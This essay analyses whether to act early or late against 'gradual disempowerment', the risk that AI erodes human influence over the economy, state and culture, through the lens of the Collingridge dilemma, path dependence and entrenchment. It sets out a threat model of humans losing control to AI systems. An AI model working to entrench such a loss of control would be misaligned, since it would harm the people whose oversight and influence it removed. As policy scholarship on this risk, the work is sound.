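# The Collingridge dilemma in timing interventions against gradual disempowerment

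## Gradual disempowerment and the dilemma of control

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. This hypothesis is fairly new. Anyone who takes it seriously has to decide whether to act soon, while people still do most of the work of running a society, or later, when the effects of AI on human influence are easier to see. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, claimed in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people can easily change a technology before they know its effects but find it hard to change once they do. Later writers named this general problem the Collingridge dilemma.

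### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that incremental improvements in AI would be enough for people to lose control, provided that machines eventually outcompete them in almost every role that keeps a society running, including labour, decision making, art and companionship. Most other accounts of AI risk describe a sudden loss of control, in which AI becomes far more capable in a short time or many AI systems turn on their operators together.

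Kulveit and colleagues, who first published their argument in January 2025, begin with the claim that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. They do so partly because people exercise explicit control by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, a company needs staff, and a song or religious doctrine survives only if people choose to repeat it. This dependence gives people leverage even when they don't deliberately use it. For example, a ruler considering whether to order troops to fire on a crowd has to take into account that they may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues add that this leverage is hard to notice because no society has yet had to do without it.

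AI could weaken both kinds of influence. If a firm replaces some of its staff with cheaper AI and its competitors do the same to stay in business, wages make up a smaller part of national income and household purchases steer a smaller part of production. A state that collects most of its revenue from automated firms and uses AI for policing and administration has less need of its citizens' cooperation. Elections may continue, but voters will struggle to judge decisions that officials have handed to machines. In culture, AI systems that write, recommend and converse can spread ideas whether or not those ideas suit the people who live by them. All of this can happen without anyone intending it, because firms and ministries that hold back do worse than those that go ahead.

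The losses also reinforce one another. Companies can turn economic power into political influence and use it to obtain laws that increase their economic power, while the media shape what people demand from companies and the state. A public that hoped to use the state to repair the economy might therefore have lost its influence over the state as well. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk existential because they think people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes at all, perhaps even unable to meet their own basic needs.

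This argument rests on mechanisms, and its starting point can be disputed. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume society's institutions are healthy to begin with. If they are not, the causal account and the remedies based on it may need revision. The objection does not refute the mechanism, since a government that already neglects its citizens can still come to need them even less. But if human influence was already declining before AI arrived, the period in which change is easy may be closer to ending than the technology's age suggests.

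The word "gradual" indicates little about how long disempowerment would take. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the argument, uses it to mean gradual compared with the standard scenarios of sudden takeover, much as "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with an overnight jump in AI capability. A loss of influence could be gradual in this sense and still happen too fast for a legislature that needs several years to pass a law.

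### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase what they have, but their share of total influence falls. In absolute disempowerment, people become less able to get what they want or need.

The relative form can coincide with prosperity. Suppose that households account for 60 of every 100 units of spending. Over some decades their spending doubles to 120, while total spending grows to 1,200 because automated firms trade mostly with one another. Households now have twice the goods, but their share of spending has fallen from 60 percent to 10 percent. A family eats better and travels more than its grandparents did, but the new roads and power lines near its town are placed to serve the data centres because they bring in nearly all the revenue. The same family would experience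 the absolute form if its wages disappeared and it could no longer pay for electricity because the data centres had bid up the price.

Relative disempowerment may give no clear signal, because it need not hurt people and would appear as progress in income statistics. Most people would have an obvious grievance only once absolute losses began, and by then they would have a much smaller share of the influence needed to respond.

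### Collingridge's statement of the dilemma

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out Collingridge's two conditions for avoiding the harms of a technology. People must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it in a way that avoids them. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. As Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted in *The Collingridge Dilemma* (Morozov, 2012), "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen ..."

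Collingridge's example was the car. Croy explains that in 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, the harm from lead in petrol or the effect on social life. Today these harms are well known, but cars are very difficult to change because so much else has developed around them. Collingridge called this growing resistance to change "entrenchment".

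The dilemma contains two problems. The information problem, which Collingridge called the "prediction horn", is that people cannot foresee harms well while change is still easy. The power problem, which he called the "control horn", is that change has become costly or blocked by the time people know the harms. The two need different remedies, because research can reduce ignorance but does little by itself to move an industry that profits from things as they are. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, divides the capacity for control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A government may understand a risk very well and still lack any one of these.

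The two problems can also make each other worse. The same article discusses work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on natural resources such as fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much exploitation the stock can bear. Political pressure favours optimistic estimates, and overfishing follows despite laws meant to prevent it. In such cases, those who gain from the activity do not have to refute the evidence as long as it remains unclear. Firms that profit from replacing people with AI could benefit from uncertainty about human influence in the same way.

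Writers on AI policy now routinely use the dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes sectors, people may recognize the harm only once it is serious. Both apply the dilemma to AI in general, but gradual disempowerment is in some respects a harder case.

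### The argument in five steps

Applied to gradual disempowerment, the dilemma takes the following form:

1. Early on, people know too little about how AI will reduce their influence to choose well among the possible measures.
2. Early action is cheap, because few firms, public offices and habits depend on AI yet.
3. Later, people know more, because they have seen which losses of influence occur and how.
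4. Later action is blocked, because too much depends on AI and too many interests defend it.
5. Therefore no moment is a good one for acting.

Collingridge never wrote out his dilemma as a formal argument, but Croy does. A technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is expensive and slow. Control is therefore impossible early on and infeasible later. In this version, the conclusion depends only on ignorance at the early stage and obstruction at the late stage.

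The dilemma assumes that early action is easy and that knowledge grows over time. Together, these assumptions explain why it is hard to choose when to act, since acting early and waiting each have an advantage the other lacks. If early action were difficult, the main reason for moving quickly would disappear. If knowledge did not grow, waiting would gain nothing, and a poorly informed early measure might be the best one available.

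The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the five steps, that there is no useful period between "early" and "late". Croy rejects this assumption, arguing that people can predict the consequences of many technologies with some reliability, which increases with experience. He contrasts the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990, which was also new but whose consequences people could forecast far more accurately. He therefore recommends "slipping between the horns" and finding out how well people can predict the consequences in each case.

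*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) traces the dilemma to separate assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and adds that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late". This vagueness makes the dilemma difficult to apply to AI, which firms and governments adopt at different speeds in different places. In the same country and year, it could be late to intervene in the use of AI in customer service but early to intervene in its use in the courts.

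Collingridge did not accept the pessimistic conclusion as final either, though a reader who knows only his famous statement of the dilemma could easily think he did. Much of his book is about ways out of it, above all favoring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that the literature on responsible innovation cites the dilemma far more often than it engages with the arguments that followed it.

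The historical record also counts against reading the fifth step as a general law. Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews the decades since and concludes that experience clearly refutes the claim that control is completely futile, although the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread. Industrial democracies put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up later, as regulation largely caught up.

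Two qualifications in the same article make this less reassuring for gradual disempowerment. First, catching up counts as success only if the damage does not become irreversible in the meantime. Second, according to the article, risks are harder to manage when they depend heavily on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, and when the technology is diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. Gradual disempowerment fits both descriptions, whereas the chemistry of car exhaust stayed the same while regulators worked on it.

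### When the ability to intervene is what people lose

Gradual disempowerment differs from Collingridge's cases in that the harm is largely a loss of the means to correct it. People lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, and they would need that influence to reverse the loss. The power problem would therefore get worse even if no industry lobbied against reform. Smog, by contrast, damages lungs but leaves a parliament as able as before to pass a clean-air law. Carmakers may lobby against the law and delay it for years, but the state that finally adopts it still depends on voters, taxpayers and officials.

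Institutions could also lose their understanding of the problems they face. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which considers a world around 2049, describes a "capacity inversion". As crises become more frequent, institutions invest in rapid response and neglect deep expertise, because rapid response brings the better return at each stage. Eventually their officials can react to past harms but no longer understand the underlying problems well enough to prevent new ones. This is a conceptual proposal about a hypothetical future, and institutions might well notice the decline and pay to keep their experts. Still, it points to an unstated condition in the third step. Evidence about AI's effects may accumulate over time, but it helps a society to act only if some of its decision-makers can still interpret it.

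Collingridge's framework makes this difference easy to miss. Liebert and Schmidt argue that he looks at technology from the outside, roughly as an engineer observes a machine tool, predicts what it will do and adjusts it. Genus and Stirling report that other critics made a similar complaint, and that Collingridge replied that technology obviously has a social and institutional side. The simplification matters little for the car, because the regulator stays more or less intact while the technology spreads. A society undergoing gradual disempowerment has no such outside position, because AI is changing its legislatures, courts and newspapers.

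The fourth step then becomes a stronger claim than Collingridge's. He described late control as "costly and slow", which implies that it is still possible. Gradual disempowerment might instead reach a point of no return, after which no feasible action could restore people's lost influence. Whether such a point exists is uncertain. People might lose most of their economic influence but keep a legal veto that officials still respect, or lose influence in one country and keep it in another. But if such a point exists, a government that waits for better evidence may no longer be able to act by the time it is convinced.

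## Is early action cheap, and does later action know more?

The first three steps of the argument are that people know too little early on, that early action takes little money or effort, and that people know more later. Car exhaust fitted all three fairly well, but gradual disempowerment may not.

### What people do not know

The ignorance in the first step concerns whether people will lose influence, how they would lose it, and which remedy would work. Nobody knows any of these for certain, and progress on one can leave the others open.

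It is uncertain whether gradual disempowerment will happen, partly because we don't know how people will respond to it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the loss worse. One firm automates, its competitors follow, and nothing slows the process. Jedlička finds this unrealistic because people interpret what is happening to them and organize against it, and their beliefs can matter more than the facts. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might likewise force restrictions on it before it has taken many.

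This objection shows that the scenarios leave something out, but resistance would have to be strong as well as likely. Jedlička also lists countermobilization and lock-in among the neglected social forces, and both could work against those who resist.

Part of the disagreement is about values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that any verdict on lost influence requires deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. For example, a pensioner might have a generous state income and a vote that no longer affects anything. Some people would say she has lost something essential, while others would say she has never been better off. More data about her life would not settle this, so waiting cannot remove that part of the uncertainty.

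The route to disempowerment is also uncertain. In the best-known account, AI replaces people, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes another possibility. People will probably compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI systems. If those teams outcompete people who work alone, and their work expresses values that people working alone would not have expressed, important work could drift away from human values while people still do it. A law requiring firms to keep human staff would slow replacement but do little about this drift.

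People know least about the remedy. In the first version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues write that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They can't yet say how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. They are also unsure whether more direct democracy would help, because it could leave the state more exposed to a culture that AI had already changed.

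### Acting on part of the knowledge

Few interventions require answers to all of these questions. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare regulating AI to closing borders in a pandemic. In the first weeks, a government may not know how deadly the disease is, but it knows that travellers carry it. Months later it has much better information, but closing the borders may achieve little because the disease is already in the country. The case for strong intervention can therefore weaken as the evidence improves.

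The comparison depends on knowing how the harm spreads, which is fairly clear for a pandemic. For gradual disempowerment, some measures require more knowledge than others. For example, a law could require ministries to publish how many welfare claims officials decide and how many software decides. Its supporters would need only a reasonable suspicion that influence is shifting away from people, and a rough idea of where to look.

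A tax on AI revenue that paid every citizen an income would require much more knowledge. Its supporters would have to know that people lose influence mainly through lost earnings, and that the payments would restore that influence as well as living standards. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second point. States have had to listen to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' taxes. If citizens instead depend on payments from the state, the state gains leverage over them, so the policy worsens the political problem while easing the economic one.

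People can also learn about a technology's likely effects before it spreads. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes that researchers try to predict, as early as possible, which futures are likely if a technology stays unregulated and which regulations people in those futures would accept. Such studies could show, for example, whether people who rely on an AI adviser for every vote still feel able to overrule it.

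Technological forecasts can be badly wrong, so an early measure is safer if it would still be useful after a forecast fails. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recall that for more than a decade forecasters kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off or decline, while the industry went on growing by roughly 25 percent a year. AI has produced similar surprises. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, to resist AI for several years at least. Kolt and colleagues note that o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved over 25 percent of them when previous models had managed 2 percent.

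### What early action costs

Early action is easier in that few people yet depend on the technology and few interest groups defend it. But a society that limits AI also gives up whatever the AI would have produced. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and add that the more value a society gives up through a limit, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

Suppose a law requires a loan officer to examine every application to a bank. At first the software is hardly better than the officer, and obeying the law costs the bank 50,000 dollars a year. The fine is 1 million dollars and the regulator catches one offender in ten, so cheating would cost 100,000 dollars on average, and the bank obeys. Some years later the software is far better, and obeying costs 2 million dollars a year. Cheating is now cheaper, so the bank lets the officer approve hundreds of the software's recommendations an hour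 without reading them. The law hasn't changed and the officer still signs every loan, but the software now makes the decisions.

A limit can therefore be easy for a legislature to adopt but hard to enforce ten years later. The legislature could raise the fine or pay for more inspectors, but it would then face the late, difficult struggle that early action was supposed to prevent.

Competition between countries has a similar effect. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence and others do not, the countries where people have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies. They therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps and to depend on international coordination. A country gives up much less by requiring information to be published than by imposing a ban, because publishing a number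 does little to slow its economy.

Early action can also miss its target. Stout (2026) writes in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that the hard question is where the risk attaches and whether a proposed rule reaches that point. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of early attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, in which legislators drew the boundaries so clumsily that researchers could easily work around them. A law against "AI in public administration" might prohibit a harmless spelling checker yet permit an old scoring formula that decides who gets a council flat.

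Rules can favour companies that are already large. Truth on the Market's *AI Entrepreneurialism and the Next Technological Ecosystem* (2025) counts low entry costs among the conditions for broad innovation, and notes that open-source models make experiments cheaper for individuals and small teams. A compulsory audit that costs 500,000 dollars would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns 5 million dollars a year, but only 0.0005% of the revenue of one that earns 100 billion. In most fields the harm would be reduced competition. A rule meant to prevent gradual disempowerment would also work against its own purpose, because large companies can turn economic power into political influence.

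Handing the problem to experts raises a similar difficulty. Parson recommends giving technical agencies more authority over fast-moving technologies, and he acknowledges that this moves some power from elected bodies to technocrats. That shift may be acceptable for the sake of safe laboratories, but it is harder to accept in a policy meant to preserve ordinary people's influence.

Some early action would have smaller drawbacks than these examples suggest, because current law already favours replacing people. Employers must pay a minimum wage, social security contributions and the cost of workplace safety, and workers pay income tax. Kulveit and colleagues observe that few equivalent burdens apply to AI systems. Reducing taxes on wages would make human work more competitive without forbidding anyone to use AI. The government would have to find the revenue elsewhere, but would not have to decide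 in advance which uses of AI are dangerous.

### The case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, has long argued that early control costs much more than it appears to. In the institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he defends "permissionless innovation", the freedom to develop and use new technologies without prior approval. The opposing precautionary principle requires innovators to show first that a technology will do no harm. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer predicts that a society that chooses precaution will have fewer services, lower-quality goods, higher prices, less growth and a lower standard of living.

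These losses are easy to overlook because the people who bear them don't know it. Someone whom an AI system wrongly refuses a loan can complain to a newspaper, but someone who would have recovered with a medicine that nobody developed doesn't know to complain. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), which Thierer wrote for the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, illustrates this with Wilbur Wright, who said that anyone who wanted perfect safety should sit on a fence and watch the birds, and people would never have flown if he had done that himself. Small losses also accumulate. If rules reduced the growth of average income from 2 percent a year to 1.5 percent, incomes after thirty years would be about 14 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

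In an earlier essay for the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer also complains that scholars use the dilemma to argue for controlling technologies while they are young, but seldom provide a detailed blueprint. When they do make a specific proposal, such as a federal robotics commission, he says it addresses harms that are still hypothetical. He expects societies to adapt as they have before and to "muddle through". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise finds that the instinct to legislate is usually stronger than the justification for it.

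Early action against gradual disempowerment faces a serious objection. The benefits of AI are partly visible already, the harm is disputed, and the researchers who are most worried admit that they have no plan. A government that imposed broad limits would give up real benefits for an unproven remedy. It might also take longer to understand AI, because people learn much of what they know about a technology by using it.

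Thierer's alternative also has a weakness here. According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and use targeted laws against specific abuses. Gradual disempowerment might never meet that test. Each step could be small, lawful and profitable, with no abuse for a targeted law to punish. Muddling through also depends on people still being able to change course. When societies adapted to the railway and the internet, employers still needed workers and states still needed taxpayers, which gave people some leverage.

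Thierer accepts that governments can use technology to expand their powers and limit liberties, which is one of the routes to disempowerment. His objections are strongest against broad restrictions on developing and using AI, and much weaker against measures that reduce production only slightly, such as publishing which decisions officials have handed over to AI. The second step is true of those measures but doubtful for the rest.

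### Why waiting may teach people little

The third step assumes that experience will gradually replace guesswork. This mostly happened in the pollution cases that Parson reviews. Campaigners often lost the first round or two, but the damage grew with traffic and industry, which made it easier to show that controls were necessary. With gradual disempowerment, growth could make it harder to show that people have lost influence, because the same growth makes them richer.

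Prosperity hides relative disempowerment in the state and in culture, as well as in household income. Kulveit and colleagues describe a government in which AI has taken over much of the administration, policing and justice. Crime and petty corruption fall, and public services improve. Citizens have good reason to be satisfied, but they can no longer do much to change the government. Their cultural example is Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools and digital media to make more elaborate traditional art and share cultural knowledge more widely, while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

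Even the most closely watched figures could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none is left for people. Wages rise at first, because AI makes workers more productive at the tasks they still do, and then collapse before automation is complete. An economist who studied only the early years would conclude that AI was good for workers. Actual wages may behave differently, but the model shows how more years of data could make people more confident in the wrong conclusion.

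Job statistics could also miss the change if AI replaces tasks within a job. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, contrasts this with earlier machines, which replaced whole jobs or stages of production. A hospital might employ as many nurses as before while software decides which patient they see next and what they do, so the number of nurses would not show that they had lost their discretion. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about armed forces, where human control could decline too subtly for anyone to notice before commanders have given up their authority.

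Researchers would also struggle to find a society for comparison. A doctor studying smog can compare a polluted city with a clean one, but no society has yet run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues also note that there is often no external reference point for measuring how well an institution serves people.

The nearest substitute is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs its citizens' taxes less. Such states tend to be more independent of their citizens, which supports the general mechanism. But they still need human soldiers and clerks, so they show only part of what AI might do. Countries that adopt AI slowly could serve as a comparison until competition pushed them to catch up or their economies came to depend on countries that adopted it sooner.

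Some of the evidence may exist without reaching anyone who could use it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes a data engineer who adds a step that converts addresses into map locations to a system that scores people for risk. The step also brings in the demographic make-up of each neighbourhood. The engineer sees it as a routine technical improvement, and the people responsible for fairness never hear of it, so no single person knows enough to act. If thousands of organizations each hand over a few decisions to AI, the combined effect could be just as hard to see.

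Waiting will probably help most in showing what route disempowerment takes, since people will see which decisions move to machines first. It helps much less with remedies, because a society that only waits will not learn which ones work. In Parson's pollution cases, people learned which controls were feasible because engineers tried to build them and governments and industry argued over the results.

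### Whether understanding declines before or after delegation

Knowledge gained later is also useless if people have lost the ability to interpret it. Writers on gradual disempowerment disagree about when this ability declines. Some think people lose it by delegating decisions to AI. Others think it had already weakened before AI arrived, and that this is one reason people delegate so readily.

Subramanyam Sahoo defends the first view in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. His simulation tracks an institution's capacity to question and change what AI recommends. Each year the institution loses 8 percent of this capacity if it delegates all its decisions, and proportionately less if it delegates only some. It loses another 9 percent if its staff don't use the capacity. An institution that did both would lose 17 percent a year, and half its capacity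 in less than four years. As capacity falls, the institution delegates more, which reduces its capacity further.

In this model, institutions that begin with high capacity can challenge the AI and keep delegation moderate, while those that begin with low capacity end up delegating everything. Sahoo finds that institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years under his main assumptions, and after 8 to 50 years under others.

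The threshold appears every time, which he takes as a sign that it is real. But in his equation, capacity can fall or stay level but never rise, so the model cannot represent a ministry that retrains its staff after a scandal, for example. He therefore assumes much of the irreversibility that the model appears to demonstrate.

As historical evidence, Sahoo also cites US federal spending on prevention, which by his classification fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and did not recover after the financial crisis. His figures need checking, because he also puts prevention at about 86 percent of all federal spending before the crisis, when that spending exceeded $2 trillion a year. If the decline is real, it began long before governments could have delegated much to AI, which fits the rival view better than his own.

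Those who think the decline came first can point to other evidence from the United States. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the citizens generally lost. Neither finding settles the matter, because people with poor literacy may still notice that they have lost influence, and a study of one period can find unequal influence without establishing that it was falling.

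Both accounts could be true, since weak institutions may delegate sooner and become weaker as a result. Whether delegation or decline came first still affects when to act. If delegation causes the decline, limiting delegation now preserves a society's ability to learn later. If the decline came first, people are already worse at reading the evidence than the dilemma implies, and their understanding may not improve while a government waits.

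### Two past technologies

In Collingridge's account, knowledge and control change together as a technology ages. Parson examines them separately and finds that one can be weak while the other is strong. He describes three classes of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three they have found difficult.

| Class of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier: new technology with a familiar cause of harm | Good | Often contested, but known methods work | Pollutants from combustion |
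| Easier: precaution built into the system | Limited | Strong, with few operators and little opposition | Nuclear power, civil aviation |
| Easier: extreme dangers from scientific research | Very weak | Very strong, through funding and small research communities | Recombinant DNA |
| Harder: newly discovered cause of harm | Disputed at first | Weak, because the activity is already widespread | Smog, damage to the ozone layer |
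| Harder: harm that depends on how people respond | Weak | Weak, because rules must reach many users | Smartphones, genetic enhancement |
| Harder: loosely defined technology | Very weak | Weak, because rules miss their target or are easy to evade | Artificial intelligence, synthetic biology |

Recombinant DNA is a technology that people controlled in time. In the early 1970s biologists began to combine genetic material from different organisms. Some experts feared that a modified organism could escape and spread catastrophically, others thought this implausible, and nobody could calculate the probability. The researchers observed a moratorium while experts assessed the danger, then resumed work under stricter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe happened. Parson calls this success contestable, because the assessment may have been little more than a ritual and the researchers may have been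 lucky. The case shows at least that people can stop and restrict a technology while knowing very little about its dangers.

Regulators did not control smog from cars in time. Arie Haagen-Smit discovered how exhaust produces photochemical smog only in the 1950s, in Los Angeles, and by then millions of people depended on cars. Honest scientific doubts about his discovery became mixed with arguments from industries that stood to lose, and controls arrived slowly. Regulators eventually knew far more about smog than biologists in the early 1970s knew about recombinant DNA, but the biologists acted sooner because they were a small community whose work depended heavily on public funding.

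Gradual disempowerment falls into Parson's difficult classes because the harm depends on how people respond and the technology that produces it is loosely defined. It arguably also belongs with the newly discovered causes of harm, because regulators had no reason to monitor whether institutions serve people partly because they depend on those people. Parson found that a new cause of harm predicts delay and conflict better than a new technology does.

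AI resembles recombinant DNA in that a government would have few laboratories to supervise. Jedlička describes leading AI research as controlled by seven large American technology companies and a handful of others. But these companies have private money and a commercial reason to continue, and open-source models are already available to anyone. A moratorium on the companies' research could delay more capable systems, but it would not stop ministries or employers from handing decisions to the systems they already have.

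## How loss of influence becomes entrenched

The fourth step of the argument is that by the time people understand how AI reduces their influence, too much depends on AI and too many interests defend it for them to change course. Economists and political scientists have explained in some detail why a practice becomes harder to reverse over time. The stronger claim, that reversal becomes impossible, has much less support.

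### Increasing returns

A practice has increasing returns when each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses this idea to define path dependence, a term that other scholars often use more loosely to mean that history matters. The further people go down a path, the harder it is to switch to an alternative that once seemed just as good.

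Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from one half to two thirds, and a second red ball raises it to three quarters. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, one more hardly changes the proportions. The final mix could be almost all red, almost all black or anything in between, and it depends largely on the early draws.

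The economist Brian Arthur, whose work Pierson draws on, showed how such a process can trap people who would have preferred something else. Suppose hospitals choose between clerks and AI to settle billing disputes. Half of them value clerks at 10 and AI at 6, and the other half have the opposite preference. Each option also gains 0.1 in value for every hospital that has already chosen it, because insurers adapt to whichever is more common. While similar numbers of hospitals have chosen each option, each new hospital follows its own preference. But if chance gives AI a lead of more than 40 hospitals, that lead adds more than 4 to AI's value relative to clerks. Even hospitals that prefer clerks then choose AI, so every new hospital increases the lead.

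Arthur traced increasing returns to set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. All four could affect a city that uses AI to allocate council flats. The city spends heavily on cleaning its records and connecting its databases, and would lose the benefit of that spending if it went back to caseworkers. Its staff learn to work with the software and the supplier improves it, while nobody improves the old procedure. The courts and the benefits office start exchanging data in the software's format, which a caseworker's notes don't fit. Young people who expect casework to disappear train for something else, so the city would struggle to hire caseworkers if it wanted them.

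Railways show how long such a choice can last. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, explains that new railways nearly always adopted the gauge (the distance between the rails) of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers favoured another. Gauges outlasted the equipment built for them because a railway had little reason to convert unless its neighbours did too. Yet politics could still settle which gauge prevailed. Jedlička notes that the Gauge Act of 1846 ended Britain's "gauge war", and that the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped a single gauge replace more than twenty others.

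The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that people often get stuck with a bad choice. They argue that if an option would be profitable in the long run, investors have good reason to support it through its early losses, because patents and property rights let them keep the gains. Discussing this objection, Pierson thinks it has some merit for choices between products, but points out that nobody can patent a good political institution. An investor who restored citizens' influence over the state would have the same problem, since everyone would benefit without having to pay.

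Pierson also argues that reversal is often harder in politics than in markets. Unlike a firm, a badly run ministry seldom has rivals that people can switch to. Politicians have short time horizons, and the rules of most political institutions favour existing arrangements. When policy fails, voters struggle to tell which part of a complicated system was responsible.

Power can also reinforce itself. According to Pierson, a group with a small advantage can use public authority to rewrite the rules in its favour, which increases the advantage. Its opponents eventually stop resisting because they expect to lose, and with less open conflict, the imbalance between the two sides is harder to see. If companies that own AI gained power this way, a country might look politically calm even though its citizens had very little influence left.

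Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) argue in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* that a society escapes a locked-in path only when something other than the market and the technology itself disrupts it. Legislation could do this, as it did for the British railways. But in gradual disempowerment, AI would be changing the legislature too, so this outside force could weaken just as the lock-in grew stronger.

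### Collingridge's sources of inflexibility

Collingridge reached similar conclusions by studying particular technologies, including nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. Genus and Stirling explain that he judged how controllable a decision was partly by its "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proved wrong. Besides entrenchment, he identified competition, large scale and expert dogmatism as reasons technologies become hard to change.

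Entrenchment makes a technology harder to control because other activities adapt to it. Suppose a court introduces AI to summarize the documents it receives. Lawyers also use AI, and they file ten times as many pages as before because writing them costs almost nothing. If the judges later want clerks to read everything again, the court would have to hire far more clerks than it used to employ or persuade the lawyers to write less.

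Competition reduces the alternatives. Collingridge noticed that competitors can take one future so much for granted that they compete only over how to reach it and nobody explores others. If every large bank expects AI to approve its loans, software companies will stop making good tools for human loan officers. A bank that later wanted to restore human judgment would have to pay someone to build them.

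Expectations of growth can have a similar effect. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which energy planners assumed demand would rise and built power stations in case it did. Consumers then adjusted to the plentiful supply, so demand rose as predicted. Because the planners feared shortages more than waste, expanding the existing system looked safer than trying another. Data centres could follow the same pattern if companies build more computing capacity than they need, cut prices to fill it, and treat the new use as a reason to build more.

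Large scale makes mistakes slow and expensive to correct. Collingridge looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. A big data centre has all of these, but an organization can rent AI software without owning one. It may be able to cancel the contract within a month, which makes its use of AI look unusually easy to reverse.

Rebuilding human expertise takes longer than switching off the AI that replaced it. A hospital can immediately switch off the software that reads its X-rays, but if it has dismissed its radiologists and medical schools have stopped training new ones, it will wait years for replacements. A regulator who looked only at the software would therefore underestimate how hard the arrangement had become to reverse.

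Collingridge complained about which experts get to define what is safe. In the 1930s, research by Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment, became the basis for a safe exposure limit that was wrong. His research had this influence because too few others could challenge him. The same could happen with AI if most of the people who understand its effects on institutions work for the companies that sell it.

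### Skills, revenue and political power

Unlike the spread of cars, gradual disempowerment also weakens the means of reversing it. When a ministry hands its welfare decisions to AI, it may lose the staff who could run the old system and those who could tell whether the new one works. The loss need not be immediate, since retired caseworkers could train successors for some years after the change, though probably not thirty years later.

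Restricting AI becomes more expensive for a state as it comes to depend less on its citizens' taxes and more on those of automated firms. Suppose a government collects 100 billion dollars a year, of which 70 billion comes from taxes on work and 10 billion from automated firms. A law that halves the taxable profits of those firms costs it 5 billion. If automated firms later pay 60 billion and workers only 20 billion, the same law costs 30 billion, and the government would have to cut spending on pensions or hospitals. Restoring human jobs would bring back some of the revenue, but the government would need the money before those jobs existed.

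Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of that money on politics. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation. Their leaders tend to believe in advanced AI and expect large personal rewards from it. Carmakers lobbied too, but AI companies could use their own products to write a persuasive message for each voter.

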